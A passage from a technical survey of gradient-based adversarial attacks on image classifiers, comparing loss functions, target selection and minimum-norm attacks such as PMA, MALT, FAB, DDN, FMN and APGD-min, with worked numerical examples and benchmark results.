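| Probability margin | −0.76 | −0.213, 0.208, 0.004 | gradient vanishes |

### Large logits and vanishing gradients

Multiplying every logit by 100 changes no prediction, so the model has the same adversarial examples. But the logits are now (600, 400, 100), and the second class has a probability of e^(−200), or about 10^(−87). The smallest positive number in single precision is about 10^(−45). The computer therefore rounds the probability of each wrong class to 0 and that of the correct class to 1, and every weight in the cross-entropy gradient becomes 0. An attack that follows the sign of this gradient doesn't change the image.

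The probability margin fails in the same way. When p_y = 1 and all other probabilities are 0, the −∇z_y term cancels the +∇z_y in the sum, so the gradient is zero.

Multiplying the logits by 100 scales the numerator and denominator of DLR equally, so its value is −200/500, still −0.4. The logit margin grows from −2 to −200 and its gradient also grows by a factor of 100, but this doesn't change the attack because the L∞ step uses only the gradient's sign and the L2 step only its direction. However, Croce and Hein warn that an extreme rescaling could in principle make the margin loss fail too.

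The scale of a model's logits can make an attack with cross-entropy fail. In one test on a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues, PGD with cross-entropy ran for 100 iterations on 1,000 test images at an L∞ limit of 0.031, with the logits divided by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. With the original logits, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack was ineffective. Dividing them, with no other change, made the measured robust accuracy much more realistic. On the full test set, the model classifies 81.30% of clean images correctly. Its accuracy was 79.67% under APGD with cross-entropy and 41.16% under the targeted DLR attack.

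Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran 100 iterations of PGD on the same model with several losses in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*. The model's accuracy under attack was 79.12% with cross-entropy, 45.10% with DLR and 40.07% with the logit margin, which fits the argument that the margin loss still works under a constant rescaling. Accuracy was 79.69% under GAMA-PGD, an older attack that also maximises a difference of probabilities.

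Someone who uses cross-entropy or the probability margin should therefore count the zeros in the gradient, or repeat the attack with the logits divided by 10, 100 and 1,000. Some change in the result is normal because division also alters the weights of the wrong classes, but a large drop in accuracy means the first result reflected a numerical failure. The problem still occurs in practice. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) and *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) both report cross-entropy attacks that left accuracy above 0% even with ε = 255/255, which lets the attacker replace the whole image. The first paper then switched to a "modified DLR loss", but its formula has no denominator and is the plain logit margin. Readers should check the formula behind a loss's name before comparing results.

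An attack can also build the rescaling into the loss. The MIFPE loss divides the logits by the gap between the two largest, treats that divisor as a constant, and then computes cross-entropy. Dividing by the gap turns both the logits (6, 4, 1) and (600, 400, 100) into (3, 2, 0.5). Yu and colleagues add a factor that they recompute at each iteration to minimise the relative rounding error, and call the result T-MIFPE.

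On the most robust CIFAR-10 network in their L∞ tests, the losses left the following robust accuracies after 100 iterations: cross-entropy 67.96%, DLR 66.78%, the logit margin 66.70%, MIFPE 65.96% and T-MIFPE 65.95%. AutoAttack left 65.87%. The division accounted for nearly all of the gain, and the recomputed factor added 0.01 points. T-MIFPE was further from AutoAttack on a network trained with MMA, a variant of adversarial training, where it left 47.05% and AutoAttack left 39.76%.

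Yu and colleagues attribute the failures of cross-entropy to floating-point error. That explains the failure on the model by Atzmon and colleagues, but may not explain the two points gained on ordinary networks. Dividing the logits also changes how much weight the attack gives each class. For logits of (6, 4, 1), the third class receives about 5% of the upward weight before the division and 18% after it. The comparison of robust accuracies doesn't separate this effect from the reduction in rounding error.

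### When the two terms of the margin conflict

The logit margin can mislead an attack even if no gradient vanishes. It has two terms, z_s and −z_y, and the direction that lowers the correct logit fastest may also lower the wrong one. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with an image made of a single number, 0, which the attacker may raise or lower by up to 2. The correct logit falls steeply as the number increases, while the wrong logit rises gently as it decreases. The steep term dominates the gradient, so the attack increases the number to +2, where the classifier is still correct, and misses the adversarial example at a negative value.

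Ma and colleagues measure such conflicts in real networks using the input values at which the gradients of the two terms, z_s and −z_y, have opposite signs. They group these values by which term has the larger absolute gradient, add up the absolute margin gradient in each group, and divide the larger sum by the smaller. For example, if the gradient of z_s at three input values is (3, −1, 2) and the gradient of −z_y is (−1, 4, 1), the terms conflict at the first two values. The margin gradient there is 2 and 3, so the ratio is 1.5. A high ratio indicates an imbalance between the terms, but it doesn't predict how much an attack will overstate robustness.

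Four of the CIFAR-10 defences examined had much higher ratios than standard adversarial training. On those four, 20 steps of PGD succeeded more often when the attack raised z_s alone than when it maximised the full margin. With standard adversarial training, using only half of the margin made the attack weaker, as expected. On one image from a highly imbalanced model, the margin was flat along the direction that lowered the correct logit and rose sharply in the opposite direction, so the attack could succeed by first making the classifier more certain.

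Their Margin Decomposition attack uses this finding. It first maximises either z_s or −z_y, alternating between restarts, and then continues from the resulting point with the full margin. Ma and colleagues found that on six of 17 defences, robust accuracy was more than two points lower under this attack than under the best other single attack. They name label smoothing, which trains a model on labels that give the correct class less than full probability, as a major cause of the imbalance.

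### The Probability Margin Attack

Xie and colleagues kept the two stages of Margin Decomposition and replaced its logits with probabilities. Their Probability Margin Attack (PMA) proceeds as follows:

1. Start at a random point in the L∞ ball.
2. In the first stage, maximise p_s in even-numbered restarts and −p_y in odd-numbered ones.
3. In the second stage, maximise p_s − p_y from the point reached.
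4. After each step, project back into the ball, and keep the image with the highest loss.

The step size follows a cosine curve in each stage. With 100 iterations and a first stage of 25, the step at iteration k is

ε × (1 + cos(π(k − 1)/25)) for k below 25, and ε × (1 + cos(π(k − 25)/75)) from 25 on

At ε = 8/255, PMA's step size starts at 16 brightness levels, then falls to 8.5 at iteration 13 and 0.25 at iteration 24. It returns to 16 for the second stage and falls to zero by iteration 100. Unlike APGD, PMA follows this schedule whether or not the loss is rising.

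The main experiments used only one run per image, so by the published formula the first stage always maximises −p_y and the alternation never happens. The gradient of −p_y is the gradient of cross-entropy multiplied by p_y, which is positive, so the two gradients have the same sign. In effect, the tested attack took about a quarter of its steps with cross-entropy and the rest with the probability margin. Splitting the same 100 iterations over more restarts made the attack weaker. On one CIFAR-10 network, accuracy under attack was 67.72% with one run, 67.80% with two and 68.18% with five.

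Xie and colleagues attacked 29 leading models from RobustBench, with a perturbation limit of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and 4/255 for ImageNet. The table shows the models' average robust accuracy on each dataset.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, 10 models | CIFAR-100, 8 models | ImageNet, 11 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 70.40% | 41.08% | 56.36% |
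| APGD, DLR | 68.54% | 38.28% | 56.07% |
| APGD, logit margin | 68.39% | 38.15% | 55.61% |
| APGD, probability margin | 68.16% | 37.63% | 54.24% |
| Margin Decomposition | 67.60% | 37.05% | 53.93% |
| PMA | 67.48% | 36.98% | 53.66% |
| AutoAttack | 67.40% | 36.82% | 53.54% |

With APGD, the probability margin beat the other three losses on every model. Its lead over the logit margin was small on CIFAR-10 and 1.37 points on ImageNet. In the two-stage procedure, the ImageNet lead shrank to 0.27 points, the difference between PMA and Margin Decomposition. Most of the probability margin's gain in a plain search can therefore also come from using the logit margin in a better procedure.

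PMA came within 0.37 points of AutoAttack on all 29 models and took about 3% as long. This speed let Xie and colleagues test ImageNet models on a set of a million images. They write that PMA surpassed AutoAttack on three CIFAR-10 models, but their figures show two wins and a tie. All 29 models come from adversarial training, and cross-entropy fails less severely on them than on the model by Atzmon and colleagues, so the results are no evidence that PMA would work on a model with very large logits.

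Adding a second attack to PMA gained little on most models. On the ten CIFAR-10 models, adding PGD or APGD with cross-entropy lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.03 points, while adding APGD with targeted DLR lowered it by 0.05 to 0.52 points. Xie and colleagues recommend combining PMA with targeted APGD and call the combination PMA+. On all 29 models, PMA+ lowered robust accuracy 0.02 to 0.15 points further than AutoAttack did, in a quarter of the time. The targeted DLR runs would also cover the case of large logits that PMA alone might miss.

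They then combined PMA with 16 other attacks. On nine of the CIFAR-10 models, the combination measured robust accuracy only 0.07 to 0.18 points lower than AutoAttack did. On the tenth, a defence that mixes the outputs of two classifiers, it measured 67.07%, compared with AutoAttack's 68.06%. AutoAttack had therefore counted 99 of the 10,000 test images as robust although known attacks could break them.

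### Why targeted runs find more errors

Targeted APGD probably added more than the other attacks because an untargeted search can spend all its steps moving toward a class it can't reach within the perturbation limit. Suppose the L2 limit is 1.5 and there are two incorrect classes, A and B. The logit gap to A is 2 and shrinks by 1 per unit of movement in one direction, so closing it takes 2 units, which exceeds the limit. The gap to B is 3 but shrinks by 3 per unit in a perpendicular direction, so closing it takes only 1 unit.

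An attack on the logit margin first targets A, the wrong class with the higher logit. It moves 1.5 units and reaches the perturbation limit with a gap of 0.5 to A remaining. The gap to B is still 3, so A remains the strongest wrong class, and the attack keeps targeting A and makes no further progress. A run targeted at B succeeds after one unit. A random starting point might have helped, but only if it lay far enough in B's direction.

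Cross-entropy would avoid this trap. It gives A the higher probability weight, but B's gradient is three times as long, so the first step moves slightly more in B's direction than in A's. This may be one reason a first stage with cross-entropy helps PMA. With hundreds of wrong classes, though, cross-entropy can spread the attack's steps across so many of them that it doesn't get far enough towards any one.

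Croce and Hein compared untargeted APGD on the DLR loss, run from five random starting points, with nine targeted runs, one for each of the wrong classes with the highest logits. Outside MNIST, the targeted version gave lower robust accuracy in 35 of 36 cases. The exception was a defence whose output jumps instead of changing smoothly with the input. For an adversarially trained ImageNet network at 4/255, robust accuracy was 32.0% under the untargeted attack and 27.7% under the targeted one. On MNIST, the untargeted version gave lower robust accuracy for six of nine models.

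The comparison slightly favours the targeted attack, which had nine runs of 100 iterations against five. But extra computation alone hardly explains the largest differences, and the models on which they occurred point to another cause:

| CIFAR-10 defence | Untargeted DLR | Targeted DLR | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible adversarial training | 48.41% | 35.93% | 12.48 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 49.40% | 37.54% | 11.86 |
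| Feature scattering | 48.96% | 37.29% | 11.67 |
| Bilateral training, first model | 40.33% | 33.61% | 6.72 |
| Bilateral training, second model | 36.58% | 29.73% | 6.85 |
| Standard adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 46.03% | 44.28% | 1.75 |

The first four defences are the four that Ma and colleagues found to have highly imbalanced gradients. Fixing the target makes the attack try nine different wrong logits instead of one, though the two terms of the margin still conflict. The adversarial interpolation model is Zhang and Xu's defence from the previous section, where targeted DLR alone closed nearly the whole gap between APGD with cross-entropy and AutoAttack.

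*Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) proposes a rule for choosing the target class during a black-box attack. The attack starts with a short untargeted phase, then picks the wrong class that is leading and keeps that target until it succeeds or runs out of queries. This saves queries for attacks that only lower the probability of the correct class, since they otherwise drift from one wrong class to another. The paper finds the rule redundant for the margin loss, which already tracks the leading wrong class. Choosing the target at random was "catastrophic", so the success of a targeted run depends heavily on the class chosen.

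### MALT: ordering the targets by estimated distance

On ImageNet, nine targets cover less than 1% of the 999 wrong classes. AutoAttack takes the nine with the highest logits, but the linear calculation in the first section showed that a class with a lower logit can have a closer boundary. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, use that calculation to choose the targets. For each candidate class j they compute

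(z_y − z_j) / ‖∇z_j − ∇z_y‖

at the clean image, where ‖·‖ is the L2 norm. For a linear classifier this is exactly the L2 distance to the boundary with class j. In the example with classes A and B, B lies at distance 1 and comes before A, at distance 2.

MALT computes this distance for the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits, then runs targeted APGD with DLR on the nine closest. The ranking takes 100 backward passes and the nine runs take 1,800 passes, 1,900 in total, compared with 9,727 for AutoAttack. Ranking all the ImageNet classes instead of 100 did not change the result on the one network that Melamed and colleagues checked.

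They compared the two attacks on five ImageNet models at an L∞ limit of 4/255, with 5,000 test images.

| Model | AutoAttack | MALT | Additional images broken | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | 59.90% | 59.84% | 3 | 5.2 times |
| ConvNeXt-L | 58.88% | 58.82% | 3 | 5.2 times |
| ConvNeXt-L+ | 57.96% | 57.94% | 1 | 4.9 times |
| Swin-B | 56.56% | 56.54% | 1 | 5.0 times |
| ConvNeXt-B+ | 56.52% | 56.48% | 2 | 5.0 times |

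Across the five models, MALT broke every image that AutoAttack broke and ten more. On two of those ten, the successful target classes ranked 18th and 52nd by logit, so AutoAttack had never tried them. But a second run of AutoAttack from different random starting points might also have broken one or two more images. These results are much better evidence that MALT needs less compute than that it is a stronger attack.

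The distance estimate assumes that the gradients stay roughly the same between the clean image and the adversarial example. Melamed and colleagues prove a version of this for two-layer networks whose training data lies in a low-dimensional subspace. They also measured the logits of large robust networks along attack paths and found that a linear estimate matched them closely. The fit was worse on one of the images that AutoAttack had failed to break. They suspect that networks are less linear around such difficult images, which would make the ranking least reliable on the images where the choice of target matters most.

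CIFAR-10 has only nine wrong classes for each image, and AutoAttack's targeted runs already cover them all, so MALT's ranking can only help the attack reach a successful target sooner. On CIFAR-100, where the ranking can change which classes are targeted, MALT lowered the robust accuracy of four models by 0 to 0.07 points.

MALT also divides by the L2 norm, although the tests used L∞ limits. The distance formula for L∞ requires the dual norm, which is the L1 norm of the gradient difference. The two norms can rank classes differently. Suppose two classes both have a logit gap of 3, with gradient differences of (3, 0) and (2, 2). In L2 the distances are 1 and 1.06, so the first class is closer. In L∞ they are 1 and 0.75, so the second is closer. Replacing the norm would require no additional passes, but the published comparison doesn't show whether it would make the attack succeed on more images.

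## Searching for the smallest perturbation

A single run of a minimum-norm attack measures a distance for each image, and those distances give the robust accuracy at every ε. If four correctly classified images have distances of 0.3, 0.6, 0.7 and 1.2, robust accuracy on them is 75% at ε = 0.5 and 25% at ε = 1. Minimum-norm attacks are useful when there is no fixed ε, or for measuring how fast a model's accuracy falls as ε grows.

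Searching for the smallest perturbation also saves time when several limits matter. In *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, PGD with 100 restarts took 31,900 seconds to attack 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at five limits, though it could have saved some time by skipping images it had already broken at a smaller limit. FAB, the paper's own minimum-norm attack, took 12,093 seconds for all five limits with the same number of restarts. When only one limit matters, a fixed-limit attack is still the more natural choice. Both kinds of attack give upper bounds on robust accuracy because, as Scionis and colleagues note, a measured distance can be larger than the true minimum but never smaller.

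The two aims of keeping the perturbation small and making the error certain conflict, because shrinking the perturbation tends to undo the error. The attacks below differ mainly in how they balance these aims.

### A penalty weight for each image

Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack (C&W) puts both aims into one sum and minimises it:

‖δ‖² + C × max(z_y − z_s, 0)

The second term is the gap between the correct class's logit and the highest wrong-class logit, and it drops to zero once the classifier is wrong. To keep the image valid, the attack writes each pixel value as (tanh(w) + 1)/2, which lies between 0 and 1 for any w, and optimises w instead. Each iteration takes one forward and one backward pass.

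The weight C determines whether the search reaches the boundary. Suppose a linear classifier has a logit gap of 10 and a gradient difference of length 5, so the boundary is at distance 2. After the image has moved a distance s towards the boundary, the squared distance plus C times the remaining logit gap is s² + C(10 − 5s), which is smallest at s = 2.5C. With C = 0.4, the search settles at distance 1, halfway to the boundary, and finds no error. Reaching the boundary requires C to be at least 0.8.

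For a gap m and a gradient difference g, this threshold is 2m/‖g‖², so it varies widely from image to image. With the same gap and a gradient difference ten times as long, it would be 0.008. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) ran C&W on MNIST and found that the best values of C ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of 65,536. Adversarially trained models often needed the higher values.

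A very large C isn't safe either. In the linear example, the minimum lies exactly on the boundary for every C above 0.8, but a real optimiser takes steps of finite length. A heavily weighted classification term pushes the image far across the boundary, where only the weak size term pulls it back.

C&W therefore finds C by binary search, rerunning the whole optimisation for each value and lowering C after a success or raising it after a failure. The standard schedule tries nine values with up to 10,000 iterations each. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs this took Rony and colleagues more than 35 hours, although many runs stopped early. Shorter schedules found larger perturbations. The mean L2 size on ImageNet was 0.47 with the full schedule. With only 100 iterations in total, it was 0.99 when C was tuned beforehand and held fixed, and 1.58 when the iterations were split evenly across a search over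 four values of C.

### Adjusting the weight during one run

Starting again for each new C throws away most of the work. ALMA, an augmented Lagrangian attack, changes the weight while the search is running. In the textbook form of the method, c stands for the logit gap z_y − z_s, and the search minimises

‖δ‖² + μc + (ρ/2)c²

It then replaces the weight μ by μ + ρc, or by zero if that is negative, and continues from the current point. In the linear example with ρ = 0.04 and μ = 0 at the start, the first minimum lies at distance 0.67, where a gap of 6.67 remains. The weight rises to 0.27 and the next minimum lies at 1.11, then the weight rises to 0.44 and the minimum moves to 1.41. The distances approach 2 and the weights approach 0.8, the threshold that C&W has to find by trial and error, without the search having to restart.

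All of these points are still on the correct side of the boundary, though, so a practical attack has to overshoot slightly to produce an adversarial example.

Primal-dual attacks update the perturbation and the weight μ together, without fully minimizing the sum before each change to μ. At each iteration, the attack takes a gradient step on the perturbation to lower the sum and one on μ to raise it. The derivative of μc with respect to μ is c, so μ grows while the classifier is right and shrinks while it is wrong. Primal-Dual Gradient Descent (PDGD) uses this method to search for small L2 perturbations.

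The proximal version, PDPGD, also handles norms whose gradient jumps or vanishes. It takes a gradient step on the classification term alone and then applies a thresholding rule that depends on the norm. For L1, the rule moves each change toward zero by a fixed amount and sets any change smaller than that amount to zero. If the amount is 0.05, the changes (0.30, 0.04, −0.12) become (0.25, 0, −0.07).

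These attacks need about one forward and one backward pass per iteration. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 attack implementations with at most 2,000 passes per image. Under L1, both ALMA and PDPGD found an adversarial example for every ImageNet photograph within that limit. Instead of choosing C, the user chooses how fast the weight may change. If the weight grows too slowly, the run ends before the image crosses the boundary, and if it grows too fast, the attack overshoots, as C&W does with a large C. The version of ALMA that Scionis and colleagues use has no random starts, so repeating a run with the same settings does not improve the result.

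### Stepping to a linearised boundary

An attack can also avoid the weight by estimating where the boundary is and moving to it. DeepFool applies the linear distance formula to each wrong class, steps to the nearest estimated boundary, and repeats until the classifier is wrong. Each iteration needs one forward pass and a gradient for each class considered. DeepFool is fast, but it has two weaknesses that FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary) was designed to remove.

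DeepFool computes its step as if pixel values had no limits, then clips the result to the valid range, which can leave the image short of the boundary. Suppose an image has the values (0.95, 0.5), the logit gap is 1 and the gradient difference is (3, 4). The shortest L2 step is (0.12, 0.16). Clipping the first value to 1 reduces its change to 0.05, so the step closes only 3 × 0.05 + 4 × 0.16 = 0.79 of the gap. FAB instead finds the nearest valid image on the estimated boundary. In this example, it changes the values by 0.05 and 0.2125, which closes the whole gap. The calculation takes little more time than sorting the pixel values, and far less than a pass through a deep network.

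DeepFool's other weakness is that nothing draws it back towards the original image. Each step is the shortest one from the current image, and several short steps in different directions can end further away than necessary. FAB projects both the current image and the original onto the same estimated boundary, and moves to a point between the two projections. One iteration runs as follows:

1. Estimate the distance to the boundary with each wrong class and choose the nearest.
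2. Project the current image and the original image onto that boundary, within the pixel range.
3. Lengthen both steps by 5%, to make a crossing more likely, and average the two end points. The original's end point has weight a/(a + b), or 0.1 if that is smaller, where a and b are the distances of the current and the original image from the boundary.
4. If the classifier is now wrong, save the image if it is the closest so far, and shrink its perturbation by 10% before the next iteration.

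If the current image is 0.1 from the estimated boundary and the original is 1.9 from it, the original's end point gets a weight of 0.05. The weight falls as the current image nears the boundary, because the estimate was made at the current image and is most accurate near it. After the last iteration, FAB uses three more forward passes to search the line between its best adversarial example and the original. If the wrong class leads by 1 at the adversarial example and trails by 3 at the original, the first guess is a quarter of the way from the adversarial example to the original.

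Each FAB iteration takes two forward passes and one backward pass, but the backward pass must compute a gradient for every class, which on ImageNet means 1,000 gradients and a lot of memory. The targeted form picks one wrong class and uses only the boundary between it and the correct class, though it still counts any misclassification as a success. It starts with the highest-scoring wrong class and moves to the next one at each restart. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, targeting the ten highest-scoring wrong classes almost always gave lower robust accuracy than the standard form, but on MNIST the standard form was usually better.

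FAB has no step size, and multiplying the logits by a constant doesn't affect it, because the constant cancels in its distance formula. At an L∞ limit of 8/255, a CIFAR-10 network by Pang and colleagues had 90.2% robust accuracy against PGD with cross-entropy and 0.3% against FAB.

FAB's lead is less clear on larger images. The paper tested it on Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer classes, and averaged robust accuracy over three models and five perturbation limits, where a lower average means a stronger attack. Under L2 the average was 33.24% with FAB and 31.75% with PGD, and under L∞ PGD was ahead by about one point. FAB was stronger under L1, with 38.12% against 40.64%.

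### Letting the radius follow the result

Rony and colleagues proposed Decoupling Direction and Norm (DDN), an attack that uses the gradient of the cross-entropy to set the perturbation's direction and a separate rule to set its L2 size, or radius. The radius starts at 1. At each iteration, DDN shrinks it by 5% if the current image is misclassified and enlarges it by 5% otherwise. It then takes a gradient step and rescales the perturbation to exactly the new radius.

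Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, extended the idea to L0, L1 and L∞. Their attack, FMN, differs from DDN in several ways:

- Until it finds a first adversarial example, it sets the radius with the linear distance formula, adding the estimated remaining distance to the current size of the perturbation.
- After that it shrinks and enlarges the radius as DDN does, but the percentage falls along a cosine curve to 0.01% by the last iteration.
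- It shortens a perturbation that is larger than the radius but never stretches a smaller one.
- It follows the logit margin, so large logits don't wipe out its gradient.

The table shows the steps of both attacks on an image whose nearest misclassified point is at L2 distance 0.92, in the direction of the gradient. FMN first estimates this distance as 0.80, then raises its estimate by 0.15 to 0.95.

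| Iteration | DDN's radius | Classifier | FMN's radius | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.050 | wrong | 0.800 | right |
| 2 | 0.998 | wrong | 0.950 | wrong |
| 3 | 0.948 | wrong | 0.903 | right |
| 4 | 0.900 | right | 0.948 | wrong |
| 5 | 0.945 | wrong | 0.900 | right |

After five iterations, DDN's best perturbation has size 0.945 and FMN's has size 0.948. DDN then alternates between the two sides of the boundary, and each pair of iterations lowers the radius by 0.25%, because 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975. After twenty more iterations, its best size is 0.922. FMN becomes more precise by changing the radius by a smaller percentage as it runs. In a run of 1,000 iterations that starts with changes of 5%, it changes the radius by only 0.13% at iteration 900.

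Both attacks use one forward and one backward pass per iteration. Rony and colleagues chose to change the radius by 5% per iteration so that 100 consecutive reductions could take it from 1 to about 0.006, roughly the smallest change that an image file can store. Growth at that rate is slow, and DDN needs 23 iterations to get from 1 to the usual ImageNet limit of 3.

They compared DDN with DeepFool and with C&W run on its full schedule. They tested the attacks on undefended networks for both datasets and on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues. The table gives the median L2 size of the perturbations.

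| Attack | Gradients, CIFAR-10 | Undefended, CIFAR-10 | Undefended, ImageNet | Adversarially trained, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&W | 36,009 | 0.145 | 0.398 | 0.605 |
| DeepFool | 25 | 0.150 | 0.266 | 0.958 |
| DDN | 1,000 | 0.132 | 0.319 | 0.588 |

On ImageNet, DeepFool has the smallest median, although it failed on 1.5% of the images. But DDN rounded its images to whole brightness steps at every iteration, and Rony and colleagues mention no such rounding for the other attacks. Their ImageNet network takes images with 268,203 values. A perturbation with an L2 size of 0.266, spread evenly over those values, changes each one by 0.13 brightness steps, and saving the image as a file would erase it. So DeepFool's lead may partly come from perturbations that an image file can't store.

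DeepFool's weakness is more apparent on the adversarially trained network, where its median perturbation was 63% larger than DDN's. At ε = 0.5, the network's measured robust accuracy is 64.7% with DeepFool and 56.9% with DDN. Taking the smallest perturbation that any of the three attacks found for each image lowers the figure to 56.1%, so even the best of the three missed some adversarial examples within that distance.

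### How much the settings matter

Pintor and colleagues measured how much each attack depends on its settings. They ran every attack 10 to 16 times on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with different settings or starting points, and kept the best result for each image. Then they chose the single setting that worked best across all the images. The table gives the median L2 size of the perturbations on two adversarially trained networks.

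| Attack | Mądry and colleagues, tuned per image | One setting | Carmon and colleagues, tuned per image | One setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&W | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| FAB | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 1.11 |
| DDN | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| FMN | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

Few people tune an attack for each image, so the "one setting" columns are closer to practice. In those columns, the two attacks with an adaptive radius clearly lead and are nearly level with each other. On the network by Carmon and colleagues, FAB's median perturbation grew by more than half. In this test, C&W had at most 250 iterations for each value of C, far fewer than in its standard schedule, so part of its deficit comes from the shorter search.

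FAB also took longer because it computes gradients for all classes. Each of its queries to the first network took 84 milliseconds on average, compared with 24 to 26 for the other three.

FMN's advantage is larger under L1. On a network that Rony and colleagues had trained against L2 attacks, FMN's median L1 perturbation size was 8.26 with tuning per image and 9.52 with one setting for all images, while FAB's rose from 8.79 to 20.48. But FMN also has settings to choose. Its gradient step has a fixed L2 length, and a step of length 1 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by less than five brightness levels. Under L∞, Pintor and colleagues therefore tried first steps of 10, 100 and 1,000. *HO-FMN* (2024) tunes such settings automatically and starts with an infinite radius so that early exploration is not restricted.

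FMN has trouble where the loss around the original image is flat or its gradient is noisy. Pintor and colleagues suspect this is why other attacks found smaller perturbations on some robust MNIST networks. A flat loss also makes the first radius far too large, because FMN calculates it by dividing by the gradient's size, which is tiny there.

On ImageNet, the same paper only compared FMN with PGD on two undefended networks. On a ResNet-18 with an L2 limit of 0.15, FMN succeeded on 65.8% of the images and PGD on 61.7%. On a VGG-16 with an L∞ limit of 0.0004, about a tenth of a brightness step, the two attacks tied. Results at such small limits are weak evidence of how FMN would do against a robust ImageNet model.

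### Counting changed values

The L0 norm counts the values a perturbation changes. Its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so a gradient search can't use it to reduce the number of changed values. Reducing a change from 0.2 to 0.1, for example, leaves the count the same, and the count drops by one only when the change reaches exactly zero. DDN can't minimize this norm, because rescaling a perturbation never alters how many values it changes. FMN can, by keeping the largest changes, as many as the radius allows, and setting the others to zero. This cutoff is abrupt, and a removed change returns only if a later gradient step makes it large enough to keep.

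σ-zero, an attack from 2024, replaces the count with a smooth sum over all values:

Σ δ_i² / (δ_i² + σ)

For a small σ, each term is close to 1 if the value has changed noticeably and is 0 if it hasn't changed. With σ = 0.001, a change of 0.5 counts as 0.996, a change of 0.1 as 0.91 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. The function is about 1,000 times as steep at 0.01 as at 0.5. Minimising the sum together with the logit gap therefore makes the perturbation sparse by pushing small changes towards zero while leaving large ones almost untouched.

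Small changes get close to zero this way but may not reach it, so σ-zero also sets every change below a threshold to zero. It raises the threshold while the image is misclassified and lowers it otherwise, much as FMN adjusts its radius. Each iteration takes one forward and one backward pass.

Cinà and colleagues compared σ-zero with four other sparse attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks. Nearly all the attacks find some adversarial example if they can change enough values, so their success rates barely differ. The score in the table measures how close each attack came to the smallest perturbations that any of the tested attacks found. The best possible score is 100.

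| Attack | Success rate | Average score | Lowest and highest score | Passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ-zero | 100% | 98.4 | 96.7 to 99.8 | 1,998 |
| FMN | 98.7% | 85.3 | 78.4 to 92.8 | 2,000 |
| VFGA | 94.4% | 80.2 | 66.9 to 94.3 | 406 |
| PGD for L0 | 100% | 66.7 | 42.6 to 91.0 | 1,820 |
| PDPGD | 99.5% | 39.3 | 14.5 to 58.5 | 1,826 |

On four ImageNet networks, σ-zero scored 99.8 and FMN came second. VFGA, which stops early and uses few gradients, scored 71.2 and failed on 36.4% of the images. PDPGD scored 53.6, and PGD for L0 scored 39.2.

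σ-zero's lead is large and holds on every CIFAR-10 network, including one whose defence obscures its gradients. Three of the people behind AttackBench also worked on σ-zero, but they ran all the attacks with default settings under the same limit on passes. A bigger reservation is that the comparison covers only six implementations under L0, against 42 under L2 on CIFAR-10. With so few competitors, a score near 100 means that σ-zero usually found the smallest known perturbation, and a much smaller one may still exist.

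Scionis and colleagues attribute PDPGD's poor performance here to its thresholding rule. The standard L0 rule sets small changes to zero and leaves the rest as they are. They replaced it with a smoother rule to get sparser perturbations.

### APGD-min

APGD was built for a fixed perturbation limit, but an outer search can turn it into a minimum-norm attack. Under L∞, Cinà and colleagues started at 1/255, doubled the limit until the attack succeeded, and then narrowed it down by bisection. For an image whose smallest adversarial perturbation is 5.3/255, the limits would be 1, 2, 4, 8, 6, 5, 5.5 and so on, in units of 1/255. The results were good, but the search split 2,000 passes among ten runs of about 100 iterations each, and every run started from scratch.

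APGD-min, which Scionis and colleagues published in July 2026, changes the radius inside a single run instead. It works for L1, L2 and L∞:

1. The first radius comes from the linear distance formula at the original image, with the dual norm of the gradient.
2. Each iteration makes an ordinary APGD update within the current radius, using either cross-entropy or DLR as the loss.
3. If the new image is misclassified, the attack saves its perturbation if it is the smallest so far and shrinks the radius towards that size. Otherwise it enlarges the radius. As in FMN, these changes get smaller along a cosine curve.
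4. The step size changes in the same proportion as the radius. If the radius falls from 6 to 5.7 brightness steps, a step of 12 becomes 11.4.
5. At a checkpoint that calls for shorter steps, the attack halves the step size and continues from its best adversarial example.

The last rule differs from plain APGD, which returns to the image with the highest loss. With a changing radius, that image would be a poor place to continue from, because a high loss is easy to reach with a large perturbation. The scaling in step 4 also accounts for the changing radius. Without it, steps that suited the first radius would soon be too long for a smaller one and would move the image from one side of the ball to the other.

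Under the L1 norm, the attack keeps the features of L1-APGD, including the exact projection onto the part of the L1 ball that contains valid images. Each iteration again takes one forward and one backward pass, and Scionis and colleagues ran 500 iterations at a time.

The reported results cover APGD-min only in combination with other attacks. An automatic procedure divided 4,000 passes among the available attacks according to how much each one improved the result. APGD-min received 2,900 of them under L1, 3,200 under L∞ and 1,600 under L2, which is indirect evidence that APGD-min finds perturbations the others miss, especially under L1 and L∞. Like every attack available to the procedure, APGD-min needs gradients, so it can report distances that are far too large on a defence with gradient masking.

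## Black-box search using class scores

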